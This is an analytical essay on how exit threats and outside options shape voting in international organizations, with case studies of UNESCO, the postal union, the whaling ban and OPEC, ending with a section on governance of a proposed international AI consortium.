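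Smaller states have also lost votes on matters of great domestic importance. In September 2015 the Council outvoted Czechia, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia on a plan to distribute 120,000 asylum seekers among the members. Hungary and Slovakia challenged the decision in court and lost, but Hungary still took in nobody under the plan. According to Kleine, such defiance usually makes outvoting a government pointless.

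Kleine and Schramm (2025), in *Taming of the shrews*, examine the European Council, where the heads of government meet and normally decide by consensus. They think leaders protect the consensus norm from abuse when giving in would embarrass them at home. In 2016 British Prime Minister David Cameron wanted to limit the free movement of EU workers before a referendum on membership. Other leaders thought he had caused his own domestic trouble. Even Germany, a major trading partner, and Poland, whose government was an ideological ally, refused, and he got only minor concessions.

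Hungary is much smaller, but it has used its formal vetoes more than ten times as often as the average member since 2011. In 2022 it blocked €18 billion in aid to Ukraine and lifted its veto after the other governments reduced the EU funds they were withholding from it. When Prime Minister Viktor Orbán blocked a further €50 billion in December 2023, officials drafted a plan for leaders to declare publicly that Hungary would get no new EU funds, and he gave way in February 2024.

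Kleine and Schramm chose both cases because the other leaders responded, so the cases can't show how often abuse succeeds. They are some evidence that size doesn't protect a government when the others don't believe its claim. But the differences between the responses fit an explanation based on power. The other leaders could threaten Hungary's finances because it depended on EU money, while with Britain they mainly refused to give Cameron what he wanted.

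## Do threats to leave win concessions?

David Cameron had already promised a referendum on leaving the EU when he negotiated with its other leaders in 2016, and he won few concessions. The four views disagree about whether he should have expected more. Voeten and Slapin think that depends on how good Britain's alternative was and how much its departure would hurt the other members, while Kleine thinks it depends on whether those members believed the complaint was genuine. Stone expects the strongest states to get their way without threats, so a government that has to threaten in public is probably having trouble getting its way.

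Each view has cases that support it, so two research teams have tried to collect every exit or exit threat.

### How often states leave

Leaving an international organization usually takes several steps. According to Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization*, a government may threaten to leave, announce its exit, go through a waiting period and then leave, and sometimes it returns. It does not normally need the other members' consent.

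Organizations don't report membership changes to any common register, so von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched news reports and archives for *Exit from International Organizations* (2025). They found almost 500 exits since 1914, across 198 states and 534 organizations. About four-fifths were voluntary, and the rest were suspensions. Their *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026) counts 387 voluntary withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. The rate has not risen recently. It peaked in 1935–1940, when the Axis powers and others left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization, and again in 1949–1952, when the Soviet bloc left several UN agencies.

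One argument is that most withdrawals are a last attempt to bargain. A dissatisfied government first votes, lobbies and withholds money, and turns to exit when these fail. States are more likely to leave when their policies have drifted away from those of the other members, or when they are losing power, because a declining state will have even less bargaining power later, while a rising one can wait. Nationalist and populist governments often talk about leaving, but over the whole period studied they have not been more likely to do it.

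Leaving an international organization also has drawbacks. Political risk firms tend to downgrade countries that leave, other governments sign fewer treaties with them, and they are less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. These drawbacks make the outside option less attractive than it first appears, which may be why governments use it so rarely.

### Threats that go no further

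Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that, by some calculations, governments do not carry out about 90 percent of their threats to withdraw. Vabulas gave a figure of 80 percent in Khan's interview, *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book* (2025). Either figure could mean that most threats work, so governments don't need to leave, or that most are bluffs.

In *Escalating Contestations in International Organizations*, Grundsfeld, Panke and colleagues propose three reasons why a threat might not lead to exit. The organization may make concessions, the government may change, or the issue may become less important. Only the first is a success for the state that made the threat. They noted that no study had yet examined how criticism turns into threats and threats into exits, so nobody knows how many of the 80 or 90 percent of threats that don't end in exit fall under each reason.

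The African governments that threatened to leave the International Criminal Court illustrate the difficulty. Most of them stayed, according to Vabulas, because of domestic legal obstacles, a new government or renewed talks with the court. Burundi did leave in 2017, after the court began looking into abuses there. It was trying to escape accountability, so no reform of the court would have satisfied it.

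Even when a state gets what it wanted after threatening to leave, it can be hard to tell whether the threat was the reason. In 2018 President Trump threatened to take the United States out of NATO, the allies sped up their increases in defense spending, and the US stayed. But the allies had promised those increases in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, and most of them had been spending more since then.

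About half of the states that withdraw from an international organization eventually rejoin it. It is less clear how often they get the reforms they wanted. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that organizations sometimes reform after a withdrawal but that withdrawal alone rarely leads to deep change, and they do not quantify either claim.

### Threats in regional organizations

In *International Organizations in Turbulent Times*, Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi studied only organizations that restrict membership by region, such as the EU or the Gulf Cooperation Council. Across 73 of these organizations from 1945 to 2022, they counted more than 120 threats to leave and more than 50 exits.

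These numbers are hard to reconcile with the 90 percent figure. If regional members carried out only a tenth of their threats, about 12 of the 120 would have ended in departure, and around 40 of the 50 exits must have happened without a recorded threat. So either regional members carry out their threats more often than others do, or many governments leave without public warning. The second possibility would make it harder to measure the effect of exit by studying threats.

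Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi find in their book *Exit Threats in Regional International Organizations* (2025) that members threaten to leave more often when they have little influence over an organization and can't prevail in its majority votes. This fits Hirschman's account, in which people turn to exit when voice fails. The threats in the data therefore come disproportionately from states that were already losing.

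Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) then used exploratory case studies to examine how the organizations responded. Change depended on the pressure the threat created, outside events, and the balance of power and preferences among the members. Organizations that changed often came out stronger. This is not necessarily a concession, since a government that threatens to leave because it thinks a body has too much authority is unlikely to want it to have more.

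An organization can also make concessions and still lose the member. In January 2024 Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, all under military governments, announced that they were leaving the Economic Community of West African States, which had suspended them after their coups and imposed heavy sanctions on Niger. Within a month the organization lifted most of those sanctions, but the three countries left a year later.

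### What the others lose

A threat to leave gives a state leverage only if its departure would leave the remaining members worse off. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) tested an extreme version of this, whether withdrawals kill organizations. They followed 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died, meaning that they fell below three members, stopped meeting for ten years or closed their secretariat. They then estimated how much a withdrawal in one year changed the risk of death in the next, controlling for the organization's size, region and purpose and for the two world wars.

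The study found that withdrawals in general had no significant effect on an organization's risk of death, nor did several members leaving at once. When a founding member left, the estimated risk was about five times higher. Some of these founders were leaving organizations that were already failing. The Warsaw Pact, for example, lost members and then dissolved because the Cold War was ending.

Surprisingly, an organization seemed less likely to die after an economically powerful member left. The study defines such members as those in the top fifth of the membership by economic output or among its three largest economies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the shock prompts reform, or that the remaining members cooperate more easily without a powerful dissenter.

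The statistics support this less strongly than they appear to. The estimated risk of death in the year after a powerful member announced its withdrawal is effectively zero, which happens when no organization in the data died in such a year. But there were only 100 such withdrawals, and organizations died in just 0.7 percent of all the years observed. Fewer than one death would be expected even if these withdrawals had no effect, so finding none is weak evidence. The estimate for withdrawals in general is also imprecise, consistent with anything from a 60 percent fall in the risk to a sixfold rise.

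Powerful members withdrew from 51 organizations, and only five of those ever died, compared with a quarter of all organizations in the sample. The United States left 12 organizations between 1919 and 2011, none of which died, and it rejoined six. Organizations with powerful members may be sturdier to begin with, but a powerful member's departure is seldom fatal.

To explain how they survive, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas sort the cases by whether the organization reformed and whether the state came back.

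| | The state returned | The state stayed away |
|---|---|---|
| The organization reformed | US and UNESCO, left in the 1980s and returned in 2003 | US and the UN Industrial Development Organization, left in 1996 |
| The organization did not reform | South Africa and the Food and Agriculture Organization, returned in 1993 after apartheid | Australia and the International Bauxite Association, which dissolved in the 1990s |

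Only the top left cell looks like successful bargaining. In the case below it, South Africa changed rather than the organization. The US called the Industrial Development Organization ineffective and left, taking away a quarter of its budget. The organization responded by cutting staff and restructuring. Britain and Germany stayed because of those reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. The US had gotten much of what it asked for but still refused to return. Britain left in 2012, and eight more countries left over the next five years.

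Survival is a low bar, since an organization can survive with half its staff. In *After Exit*, Heinkelmann-Wild (2021) examined whether institutions kept working after the US abandoned them, using 115 cases from 1945 to 2020. His count is higher because it includes treaties and cases in which the US only stopped paying. He argues that institutions hold up when other powerful states are willing to take the lead, or when the institution has its own resources and legitimacy, and his statistical results support this. Institutions do worse when they can't do their work without something the US has. The Paris Agreement on climate change survived the first American withdrawal, while Iran stopped complying with the 2015 nuclear deal after the US left it.

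This is close to Stone's idea of structural power and makes it easier to test. A state's threat to leave should be strongest where nobody can replace what it contributes, and even a large state's contribution may be replaceable.

### The postal union

The Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, sets what national post offices pay each other for delivering mail from abroad. Poorer countries paid lower rates, and China was paying one of the lower ones. This mattered little until online shopping took off. By the 2010s the US Postal Service was delivering huge numbers of small Chinese packages at a loss, and an American seller could pay more to ship something across the country than a Chinese competitor paid to send it across the Pacific. Each of the Union's 192 members has one vote in its congress, so the US could not change the rates alone, and its complaints had brought only gradual increases.

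On 17 October 2018 the US gave formal notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union. Under the Union's rules a departure takes effect after a year, which created a deadline. The US said it would set its own delivery rates from then on, and would rather do so as a member. Outside the Union it would have needed separate agreements with other countries' post offices, and American businesses and election officials worried about disruption to parcels and overseas ballots.

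The members met for an extraordinary congress in Geneva in September 2019. They voted down a proposal, favored by the US, to let countries set their own rates immediately, then agreed by consensus on a compromise. Countries that receive more than 75,000 tonnes of letters and small packets a year could set their own rates from July 2020, within limits, and everyone else would follow in stages from 2021 to 2025. The threshold let the US go first. In return, the US promised the Union $40 million over five years and took back its notice in October, just before it would have left. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas reasonably count this as a successful negotiation by threat.

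The threat worked largely because the US would have raised its rates anyway if it had left. The exporting countries could not have kept cheap delivery into the American market by refusing, and they would also have lost the common rules for sending letters between countries. This is the situation in Voeten's model, except with votes instead of vetoes. The US was also less of an outlier than most states that threaten to leave, because post offices in other importing countries, including the Nordic ones, were losing money on Chinese parcels too.

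The old rates capped what the US could charge. In this case, a strong member showed that a common limit would soon stop binding it, and so escaped that limit even though a majority had just declined to lift it immediately. The other members gave up some money on small packages.

### UNESCO

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has been through this with the US three times, over different demands.

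The US gave notice in December 1983 that it would leave UNESCO, and left a year later. The Reagan administration complained that the agency was politicized, that its plans for a "new world information order" threatened press freedom, and that its budget, a quarter of which the US paid, was growing without restraint. Britain left too, at the end of 1985. In 1987 the members replaced the director-general, the official Western governments most disliked, and his successor dropped the information plans and kept spending down. Britain came back in 1997. In 2002 President George W. Bush announced that the US would also return, saying that UNESCO had been reformed.

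By that measure the exit worked, but it took almost 19 years. It is also unclear how much the threat accomplished, since the loss of the money would have forced cuts whatever the members thought of American complaints. The timing of the return also owed something to Bush's need for allies, as he was seeking international support for the Iraq war, which Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note.

The second dispute was about Palestine. US laws from the 1990s forbid funding for any UN agency that admits Palestine as a full member state. In October 2011 UNESCO's members voted to admit it, by 107 to 14 with 52 abstentions. They knew they would lose US funding, which by then made up 22 percent of the budget, and the US stopped paying at once. The threat was about as credible as a threat can be, since the president could not waive the penalty, but it failed to stop the majority. The agency fell into a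 financial crisis that Heinkelmann-Wild counts among the cases of decay.

In 2017 the Trump administration announced that the US would leave UNESCO again, citing bias against Israel, and the US left at the end of 2018. Palestine remained a member. The US returned in 2023 because its own policy had changed. Congress had allowed the payments to resume, and the Biden administration was satisfied with improvements in management and did not want China to gain influence while the US was absent. The US agreed to pay what it owed.

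UNESCO met the American demand for a tighter budget but refused the one about Palestine. It could trim its budget without much embarrassment, and many members welcomed the cuts. Expelling Palestine would have meant publicly reversing a vote that a large majority cared about, and American money does not seem to have been enough to persuade them to do that.

### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

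On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump ordered the US out of the World Health Organization (WHO). He had also given notice in 2020, but President Biden canceled it before it took effect. The US left the WHO in January 2026, the same month it left the Paris Agreement for the second time. In July 2025 it announced its third departure from UNESCO, which takes effect on 31 December 2026.

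In February 2025 Trump had also ordered a review of every international organization to which the US belongs. In January 2026 the government published a list of 66 bodies that the US would leave or stop supporting. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that the list includes only a handful of the about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations to which the US belongs, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization. Many of the other entries are forums, funds or programs. A few have no member states, so there is nothing for the US to leave. Where the rules require a year's notice, an exit announced in January 2026 can't take effect before 2027, and the government could still change its mind.

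The US is staying in the bodies where it has the most formal power. It has not left the UN itself, which would mean giving up its veto in the Security Council, or the World Bank, where it has the largest vote and a leading role in choosing the president.

The US had supplied 20 percent of the WHO's budget in 2022 and 2023, according to IDDRI's *The United States' withdrawal from international organizations* (2026). CIVICUS's *Civil Society’s Reform Vision Gains Urgency as the USA Abandons UN Institutions* warned that the American exit could hinder the global pandemic treaty that members had been negotiating since 2021. The remaining members adopted the treaty in May 2025, with 124 countries in favor, none against and 11 abstaining, but they left the difficult question of sharing pathogens and the resulting vaccines to a later annex. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think that such a treaty might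 not have been possible with the US taking part. At the meeting where they adopted the treaty, the members also raised their own dues by 20 percent and cut the budget they had planned for the next two years by about a fifth. China promised $500 million over five years.

Trump had complained that the WHO mishandled the Covid pandemic, that it was open to political influence and that China paid far too little. China is now paying more, but it is also gaining influence, which is the opposite of what he wanted. About two weeks after the US announcement, Argentina said it would leave too. There has been no general move to withdraw.

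The climate bodies face a harder test because the US is both a major funder and one of the largest emitters. The UN climate convention is on the list of 66, and IDDRI, a French policy institute, estimates that its secretariat could lose around 22 percent of its budget.

The US may not be using its withdrawals from 66 bodies to bargain. Negotiators who want concessions normally say what would bring them back, and the US has not done so for most of these bodies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's data stop in 2022, and in *6+1 Questions* (Duck of Minerva, 2026) they acknowledge that exits may no longer follow the historical pattern.

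### The threats nobody records

All of these numbers cover only announced threats and exits. A state whose alternative is obviously good may not need to announce anything, as in Gehlbach's model, where no member ever leaves.

Counting only public threats can greatly understate how much outside options influence an organization's decisions. Suppose a powerful state has 100 disagreements with an organization. In 50 of them, everyone can see that the state would do well on its own, so the other members soften or drop their proposal before it complains. In 30, its alternative is poor and it lets the matter go. In the remaining 20, the other members aren't sure how good its alternative is, so it makes a public threat, and it wins four times. A researcher who collects public threats will find that they succeed 20 percent of the time, but the state's alternatives changed the outcome in 54 of the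 100 disagreements.

The findings about who makes threats suggest something like this is happening. Threats come from members that can't win votes, and withdrawals come from outliers and declining states. The US is leaving small bodies where it has little say and staying in those it can control.

A list of public threats can also make threats to leave look more effective than they are. Governments may pick only the disputes they expect to win, or may threaten to leave when a concession is already on its way so that they can take credit for it at home. The list can make exit look more common as a tactic than it is, because some threats are aimed at voters and are not meant to change the organization. Nobody has worked out whether these errors are larger than the opposite one.

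A list of exits and exit threats would leave out what happened after the UNESCO vote in 2011. Ban Ki-moon, the UN Secretary-General, warned that the same American laws could cut off money to other agencies if Palestine joined them. Within days the Palestinian foreign minister said that his government would not apply to any more of them for the time being. He said it wanted to concentrate on its application to join the UN itself, so the prospect of lost funding may not have been the reason. But if it was, the US prevented a decision at several organizations that most of their members would probably have supported, without having to threaten to leave any of them.

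From outside, an informal veto would usually look like a proposal that never comes to a vote, even though a majority would have passed it. Exit data show that organizations normally outlive the departure of a powerful member, so the others may have less to fear from an exit than they think. A majority will also sometimes accept a heavy and certain loss to get what it wants, as happened at UNESCO. But the data don't record how many proposals governments gave up on because they expected a member to walk out.

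Finding concessions made without a threat would mean checking drafts and agendas to see whether proposals change when a strong member's alternatives improve or worsen. Stone's study of IMF loans comes closer to this than the exit data do, because it doesn't depend on anyone having made a threat.

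## Can one strong member block a collective limit?

In Voeten's cases, a strong state wants to do something and other states want to use their votes to stop it. With a collective limit, the positions are reversed: most members want everyone to stop or at least cut back, while one member would rather carry on and can do so without the others.

A single member can break a collective limit, but it cannot impose one on the rest. A government that wants to keep whaling or pumping oil can ignore the vote and continue, provided it has the ships or the wells. A government that wants everyone to stop can only stop its own whaling or pumping, which may achieve almost nothing and may leave more whales, or a higher oil price, for whoever continues. An outside option is therefore worth more to a member that wants to continue than to one that wants to stop.

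A member that wants to stop an activity does have leverage when the activity is a joint project that can't run without that member. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain build the Eurofighter jet together, and each makes parts that the others need. After the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, Germany would not approve the sale of 48 of the jets to Saudi Arabia. Britain badly wanted the sale but couldn't complete it alone, and had to wait until Germany dropped its objection in January 2024.

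A state can also ignore a limit without blocking it. When Voeten's superpower acts alone, everyone has to live with the policy it imposes, but a state that ignores a limit changes only its own conduct. The limit ends for the others only if they abandon it too. The two closest precedents, on whaling and on oil, differ mainly in how much reason the other states had to do so.

### The vote to end commercial whaling

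Fifteen countries set up the International Whaling Commission in 1946 to conserve whales so that the whaling industry could continue. The Commission sets catch limits by a three-quarters majority of the votes cast. This rule was easy for governments to accept because a member that objects to a new limit within 90 days does not have to observe it, and because the Commission cannot punish a member that breaks a limit, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in a 1986 case about Japanese whaling.

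In July 1982, the Commission voted by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set a catch limit of zero for every commercially hunted stock, starting with the 1985–86 season. Japan, the Soviet Union, Norway, Iceland, Brazil, Peru and South Korea voted against. The first three held roughly three-quarters of the world's whaling quota, so a majority with little or no whaling industry was telling the main whaling countries to stop. If two of the 25 had voted no, the proposal would have failed.

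The whaling states threatened to leave the International Whaling Commission. A staff report in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982) records that Norway warned a ban would threaten the Commission's future, and Japan said it would lead to the Commission's dissolution. According to the report, these warnings led the Netherlands, which had usually sided with the conservationists, to doubt whether it should support the ban.

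To keep such states on board, the conservationists settled for a three-year delay, although a two-year delay had already won 19 votes to 6 in committee. They also gave way on the 1983 limits. The committee had recommended deep cuts, but in the last hours of the meeting the full Commission added back about 6,000 whales, leaving the limits only about 2,000 below the roughly 14,000 allowed in 1982.

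The US and its allies had partly planned these concessions. They pushed for the lowest possible quotas in committee because they expected nervous governments to see a delayed ban as less likely to cause a walkout than immediate severe cuts. So the whaling states' alternatives delayed the limit and softened it in the meantime, but did not prevent it.

The conservationists worded the ban as a limit of zero on each stock so that anyone who wanted a higher number would need three-quarters of the votes. Since 1982, a little over a quarter of the votes, which before then had been enough to protect whaling, has been enough to protect the ban. *Another close call whaling moratorium* reports that in 2006 members voted by 33 to 32 for a resolution calling the ban "no longer necessary", but the ban stayed in force. In Voeten's model, the status quo favors whoever can veto a change, and this advantage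 also protects a limit already in place, even after it has lost its majority.

### American pressure on the objectors

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the whaling ban in time, which legally exempted them from it. Peru withdrew its objection in July 1983, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*, which also lists Chile as an objector. Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union kept whaling.

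The United States had no commercial whaling industry left, so it could not make whaling countries stop by refraining from whaling itself. But it controlled access to its fish market and fishing waters, which they wanted. Under a 1971 law, the Pelly Amendment, the president could ban fish imports from a country if the Secretary of Commerce certified that its fishing undermined an international conservation program. Over the following years the Secretary certified whaling countries five times. No president imposed sanctions, but each time the threat produced a promise to comply. Congress wanted faster results, and in 1979 it passed the Packwood Amendment, under which a certified whaling country automatically lost at least half of its fishing allocation in American waters.

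Japan had a large fishing fleet off Alaska. In November 1984 it agreed to end commercial whaling by 1988, and the US agreed not to certify it in the meantime. Conservation groups sued, arguing that the law left the Secretary no choice, and two lower courts agreed. The Supreme Court upheld the agreement in 1986 by five votes to four. Japan then withdrew its objection to the ban, as it had promised to do if the government won.

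Although Japan's objection had made its whaling legal, the American threat made it too expensive. The Commission's vote still mattered, because its limits were the standard for Japan's conduct under American law. But the vote would probably have achieved little in Japan's case without a strong state willing to enforce it for its own reasons. Outside power can therefore strengthen collective rules as well as weaken them.

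The US also certified the Soviet Union in 1985 and halved its fishing allocation. The Soviet Union last hunted commercially in the 1986–87 Antarctic season. Norway paused its commercial hunt after 1987 and resumed it in 1993. The US certified Norway too, but President Clinton chose not to impose sanctions. By then the American fishing fleet had replaced foreign ones in US waters, so the US had no allocation left to cut.

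### Catches and departures

The Commission's record, *Total catches since 1986*, shows how much whaling continued. The figures below are sums from that list, excluding aboriginal hunts and illegal catches. Each year includes the Antarctic season that began in it.

| Year | Commercial catch under an objection or reservation | Catch under research permits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 6,176 | 185 | 6,361 |
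| 1987 | 1,182 | 373 | 1,555 |
| 1988 | 0 | 348 | 348 |
| 2005 | 639 | 1,282 | 1,921 |
| 2018 | 606 | 640 | 1,246 |

The third column shows how Japan got around the 1984 agreement. The whaling convention lets governments issue permits to kill whales for research, and Japan began issuing them for the Antarctic the same season it stopped commercial whaling there. Its Antarctic catch grew from 273 whales in 1987–88 to 866 in 2005–06, and it sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the program was not for scientific research. Japan skipped one season and then returned with a smaller program of about 335 whales a year.

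Even in 2005, when catches were at their highest since the 1980s, hunters took only about a seventh of what the Commission had allowed in 1982. Japan, Norway and Iceland killed more than 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024, according to *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. Under the 1982 limits, whalers could have killed that many in a little over three years. The ban was not the only cause of the decline, because whalers had already depleted several large species and fewer people were eating whale meat. But catches fell by about 95 percent between 1986 and 1988, much faster than stocks or tastes usually change.

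Norway gained the clearest exemption. It objected to the ban, stayed a member and still hunts whales commercially. According to the Animal Welfare Institute, Norway caught about 2,000 minke whales a year before the ban. Its largest annual catch from 1986 to 2018 was 736. That is still far more than the ban would permit, but Norway's exemption has not led other countries to start whaling.

Iceland voted against the ban but did not object, so it was bound by it. It caught small numbers of whales under research permits until 1989 and left the Commission in 1992. SeafoodSource's *Japanese commercial whaling to resume in July* attributes the departure to the members' refusal to let the Commission's scientists propose quotas for some stocks. Iceland caught no whales while it was outside, according to the Commission's list. It rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the ban, and its commercial catches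 began in 2006. The campaign group IFAW calls the reservation legally controversial in *Commercial Whaling Opposition*. Iceland's whalers therefore gained more from its return than from its exit, because it returned with the reservation.

Japan spent three decades trying to overturn the ban from inside. It encouraged sympathetic small countries to join, and campaigners accuse it of buying their votes with aid. This effort suggests that the formal rule mattered to Japan, even though it could get around the rule and was already killing hundreds of whales a year. In 2010, the Commission considered a compromise under which it would have accepted the existing hunts for ten years in return for smaller catches. The deal would have given whalers legitimacy and saved whales, but the talks failed, partly because some governments would not endorse commercial whaling on any terms.

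In 2018 Japan proposed that the International Whaling Commission lift its ban on commercial whaling for some stocks, and lost by 41 votes to 27, according to Earth Island Institute's *IWC Rejects Japan's Push for Commercial Whaling*. Japan left the Commission on 30 June 2019. Its government said in the *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020) that members with different views of whaling could no longer coexist there. Weyrauch notes in *Exit from intergovernmental organizations* that many governments whose preferences differ from other members' never leave, and argues that whether they do depends on how much domestic opposition they expect.

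Japan still could not whale wherever it liked after leaving the whaling convention. It lost the right to issue research permits, which came from the convention, and ended its Antarctic hunts. It now whales commercially in its own waters, with quotas of a few hundred whales a year, compared with the 640 it took under permits in 2018.

### How OPEC sets its quotas

OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, limits oil production to keep prices up. Since 2016 it has usually done so with Russia and other producers in a larger group, OPEC+, which has 21 members. Each OPEC member has one vote, and substantive decisions must be unanimous. Because every member has a formal veto, OPEC is a poor test of whether one member can defeat a majority. It is still useful for seeing what outside options add to a formal veto, since members with equal votes differ in their alternatives to an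 agreement.

A quota starts from a baseline, an estimate of how much a country could produce. Members agree on how far below their baselines to produce, so most arguments about quotas are about baselines. Members often pump more than their quotas, and no one punishes them for it.

Such a limit is hard to keep, but it need not collapse when one country leaves. Suppose, for example, that five countries produce all the oil, and the price is 120 minus the total they pump. Each country pumps 20 without a limit and 14 under it.

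| Countries that keep to 14 | Price | Earnings of each country that keeps to 14 | Earnings of each country that pumps 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | – | 400 |
| One | 26 | 364 | 520 |
| Four | 44 | 616 | 880 |
| All five | 50 | 700 | – |

A country that cuts back alone gets 364 instead of 400, so it can't create a limit by itself. A country that breaks a limit the others keep gets 880 instead of 700. But the four that keep it still get 616 each, more than the 400 they would get with no limit, so they have good reason to continue without the fifth. The four lose more when the fifth country has more spare capacity, meaning extra oil it could pump at short notice. If it could pump 32, the price would fall to 32, and the other four would get only 448 each.

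Saudi Arabia has long had the most spare capacity of any OPEC member. Before the Iran war it could pump about 12 million barrels a day and usually pumped 9 or 10 million. In the early 1980s, it cut its output from about 10 million barrels a day to under 4 million to support the price, while other members exceeded their quotas. In late 1985, it gave up and raised production. The price roughly halved in 1986, and OPEC's members went back to negotiating quotas. Saudi Arabia did something similar in March 2020, flooding the market after Russia refused to make a deeper cut. Within weeks OPEC+ had agreed to cut 9.7 million barrels a day, though pressure from Washington and the pandemic's effect on demand also pushed it towards a deal.

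Saudi Arabia's ability to do without a limit has therefore helped to maintain one. It could not force other producers to restrict output by restricting its own, but it could make them worse off without a limit. This is expensive, since Saudi Arabia also earns less when the price collapses, and it works only when the strong member wants the limit.

### The United Arab Emirates and its baseline

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) wanted to produce more oil because it had invested heavily in new capacity and its quota kept some of that idle. In July 2021, OPEC+ planned to restore production gradually and to extend its agreement from April to December 2022. The UAE refused the extension unless its baseline rose from about 3.2 to 3.8 million barrels a day. The talks broke down, but two weeks later the group agreed to raise the UAE's baseline to 3.5 million, starting in May 2022. Saudi Arabia, Russia,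 Iraq and Kuwait also got higher baselines, so the deal that satisfied the UAE loosened the limit for five members.

In the example above, suppose that a country would lose 100 from damaged relations if it left. Outside, it could pump 20 and get 780 after that loss. If the others raised its quota to 17, it would get 799 and stay, and they would get 658 each instead of the 616 they would get if it left. Both sides therefore do better with the higher quota. If the country's capacity then grows so that it could pump 32 outside, it needs a quota of at least 22 to stay. The quota it demands grows as it invests in capacity, which is roughly what happened with the UAE in OPEC+.

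The veto alone doesn't explain the UAE's success. Angola had the same vote but no spare capacity, and it fared worse. In 2023 the group raised the UAE's target for 2024 by another 200,000 barrels a day while lowering the targets of African members that couldn't fill their quotas. It cut Angola's to 1.11 million barrels a day, about what Angola was producing. Angola rejected the figure and left at the start of 2024. Its departure made little difference to the oil market because it had no extra oil to pump. The same was true of Ecuador, which left in 2020, and of Qatar, which mainly produces gas and left in 2019.

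The UAE left OPEC on 1 May 2026. It had produced 3.4 million barrels a day before the Iran war, and its national oil company expected capacity to reach 5 million by 2027, according to News Ghana's *UAE Quits OPEC After Nearly Six Decades in Historic Energy Shift* (2026). The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that OPEC lost about 14 percent of its capacity, according to Drilling Contractor's *UAE announces withdrawal from OPEC* (2026). The consultancy also noted that the UAE can balance its budget at a much lower oil price than its neighbors, so a price war would hurt it less. This gives the UAE an unusually good outside option.

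If a higher quota is better for both sides, the UAE's departure needs explaining. One reason may be that, after 2021, the other members knew that raising the UAE's quota would lead to similar demands from the rest of the group, which made a deal less attractive. The quarrel also went beyond oil. Iran, a fellow member, had been attacking the UAE with missiles and drones, and relations with Saudi Arabia had deteriorated over regional politics and competition for investment. The UAE's energy minister, however, said the decision had "nothing to do with any of our brothers or friends within the group".

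Nobody can yet tell whether the production limit works without the UAE, because the quotas hardly constrain most Gulf members. The war has cut Gulf exports so much that these members are pumping well below their targets, according to The Business Times' *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady* (2026). Wood Mackenzie expects the effect of the UAE's absence to show from 2027, when the UAE can take a larger share of the market and competition could push prices down sharply.

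The remaining members are already arguing about baselines. To set quotas for 2027, OPEC+ commissioned its first review of every member's production capacity, and Iraq and Kazakhstan complained that their estimates were too low. Iraq has warned that it may leave if its quota doesn't rise, according to The Straits Times' *OPEC+ set to keep oil output unchanged* (2026). *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that Iraq held up the review on 29 November and that the group failed to agree on the main questions for 2027. In August, Venezuela was also considering leaving, according to Oil & Gas 360's *Venezuela weighs OPEC exit as producer group faces growing fragmentation* (2026). Some of this might have happened even if the UAE had stayed, since Iraq and Kazakhstan have long exceeded their quotas.

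### Whaling after Japan

A limit can outlast the departure of the member it constrains most. Japan had taken about half of all the whales killed under permits, objections and reservations in 2018, but no wave of departures followed its exit. The Commission now has 89 members, up from 39 in 1982. At its 2024 meeting it adopted a European Union resolution supporting the ban, according to The Maritime Executive's *IWC Member States Block Plans to Restart Commercial Whaling*. Antigua and Barbuda withdrew a proposal to resume commercial whaling, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*. But conservationists could not add to the protections. A proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic got 40 votes to 14, just short of the required three-quarters.

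The ban survived partly because Japan's whaling gives countries such as Australia and Brazil no reason to resume their own, and they value the whales that survive. Japan also had only a modest industry to protect and hunted close to home after it left, so its departure was an easier test than a large oil producer's would be. Each extra barrel the UAE pumps lowers what other producers earn by holding back, so they lose less by abandoning the limit. A limit is harder to keep without a strong member when that member's gains come at the expense of those who observe it.

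The two limits also differ in what happens if members can't agree. The zero catch limits for whales have no end date, so a deadlock leaves them in force. All OPEC+ quotas were due to expire at the end of 2026, and a single member could hold up their replacement.

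## Who could leave an AI consortium, and how it would vote

No AI consortium exists, and the detailed plans for one come from researchers, not governments. Whether a majority of members could force the member with the most compute to pause would depend on what the treaty let the majority order and how well that member could manage after leaving.

### Plans for a joint project

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any job a person can. The consortium's members would ban anyone outside it from developing the most advanced AI. Other researchers would leave the work with companies and let governments and investors around the world buy shares. Under that plan, each company's board and home government would decide whether to pause.

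The most concrete plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. Forethought, a research nonprofit, tentatively favors a joint project, though it expects many of the plan's details to be wrong. It thinks a US-only project would be more likely to end with one country, or one leader, controlling everything. It also thinks pooling resources could give the project a bigger lead over competitors, and so more time to slow down. It sees drawbacks too, including bureaucracy, which could let competitors catch up, and a greater risk of leaks.

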